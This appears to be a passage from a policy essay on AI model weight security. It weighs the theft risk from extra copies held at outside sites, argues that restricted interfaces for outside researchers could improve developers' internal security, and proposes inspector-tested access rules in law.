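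The distillation campaigns suggest that the weights were still worth protecting in 2026. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to collect its answers. Chinese intelligence might have the weights without sharing them with companies, so this is only indirect evidence.

Extra copies can matter even if a foreign state has a good chance of stealing the model from its developer. If that chance is 20% a year, adding the 20 independent sites from the earlier example would raise the total annual risk of theft to 35%. If the chance were already 90%, the sites would add less than two percentage points, so extra copies make little difference only when theft is already nearly certain. The thieves who target the added sites might also be criminals, who could be more willing than a state to sell or publish the weights.

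Serving outsiders could even improve security in the long run. A developer that trusts its staff may let many of them work directly with the weights, but then one dishonest employee, or a spy using an employee's laptop, could steal the weights. If the developer has to serve people it trusts less, it has a reason to build an interface that is safe even when some users are hostile. It could then move its own staff onto that interface. RAND says such restricted interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity, since fewer people need direct access to the weights.

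The developer might instead respond by giving outsiders a poor service and leaving its internal systems unchanged. RAND also warns that some of the strongest protections could take years to build. Tools for fine-tuning a model or examining its internal workings are harder to secure than a simple API and might reveal more about how the developer built the model.

A law could start with ordinary API access and add these tools once an independent inspector has tested them. It could also require the developer's staff to use the same restricted interface wherever their work allows. If a developer claims that its API isn't secure enough for 100 vetted researchers, the inspector should ask how the developer protects the same model from thousands of employees, and whether those employees should be using the model yet.
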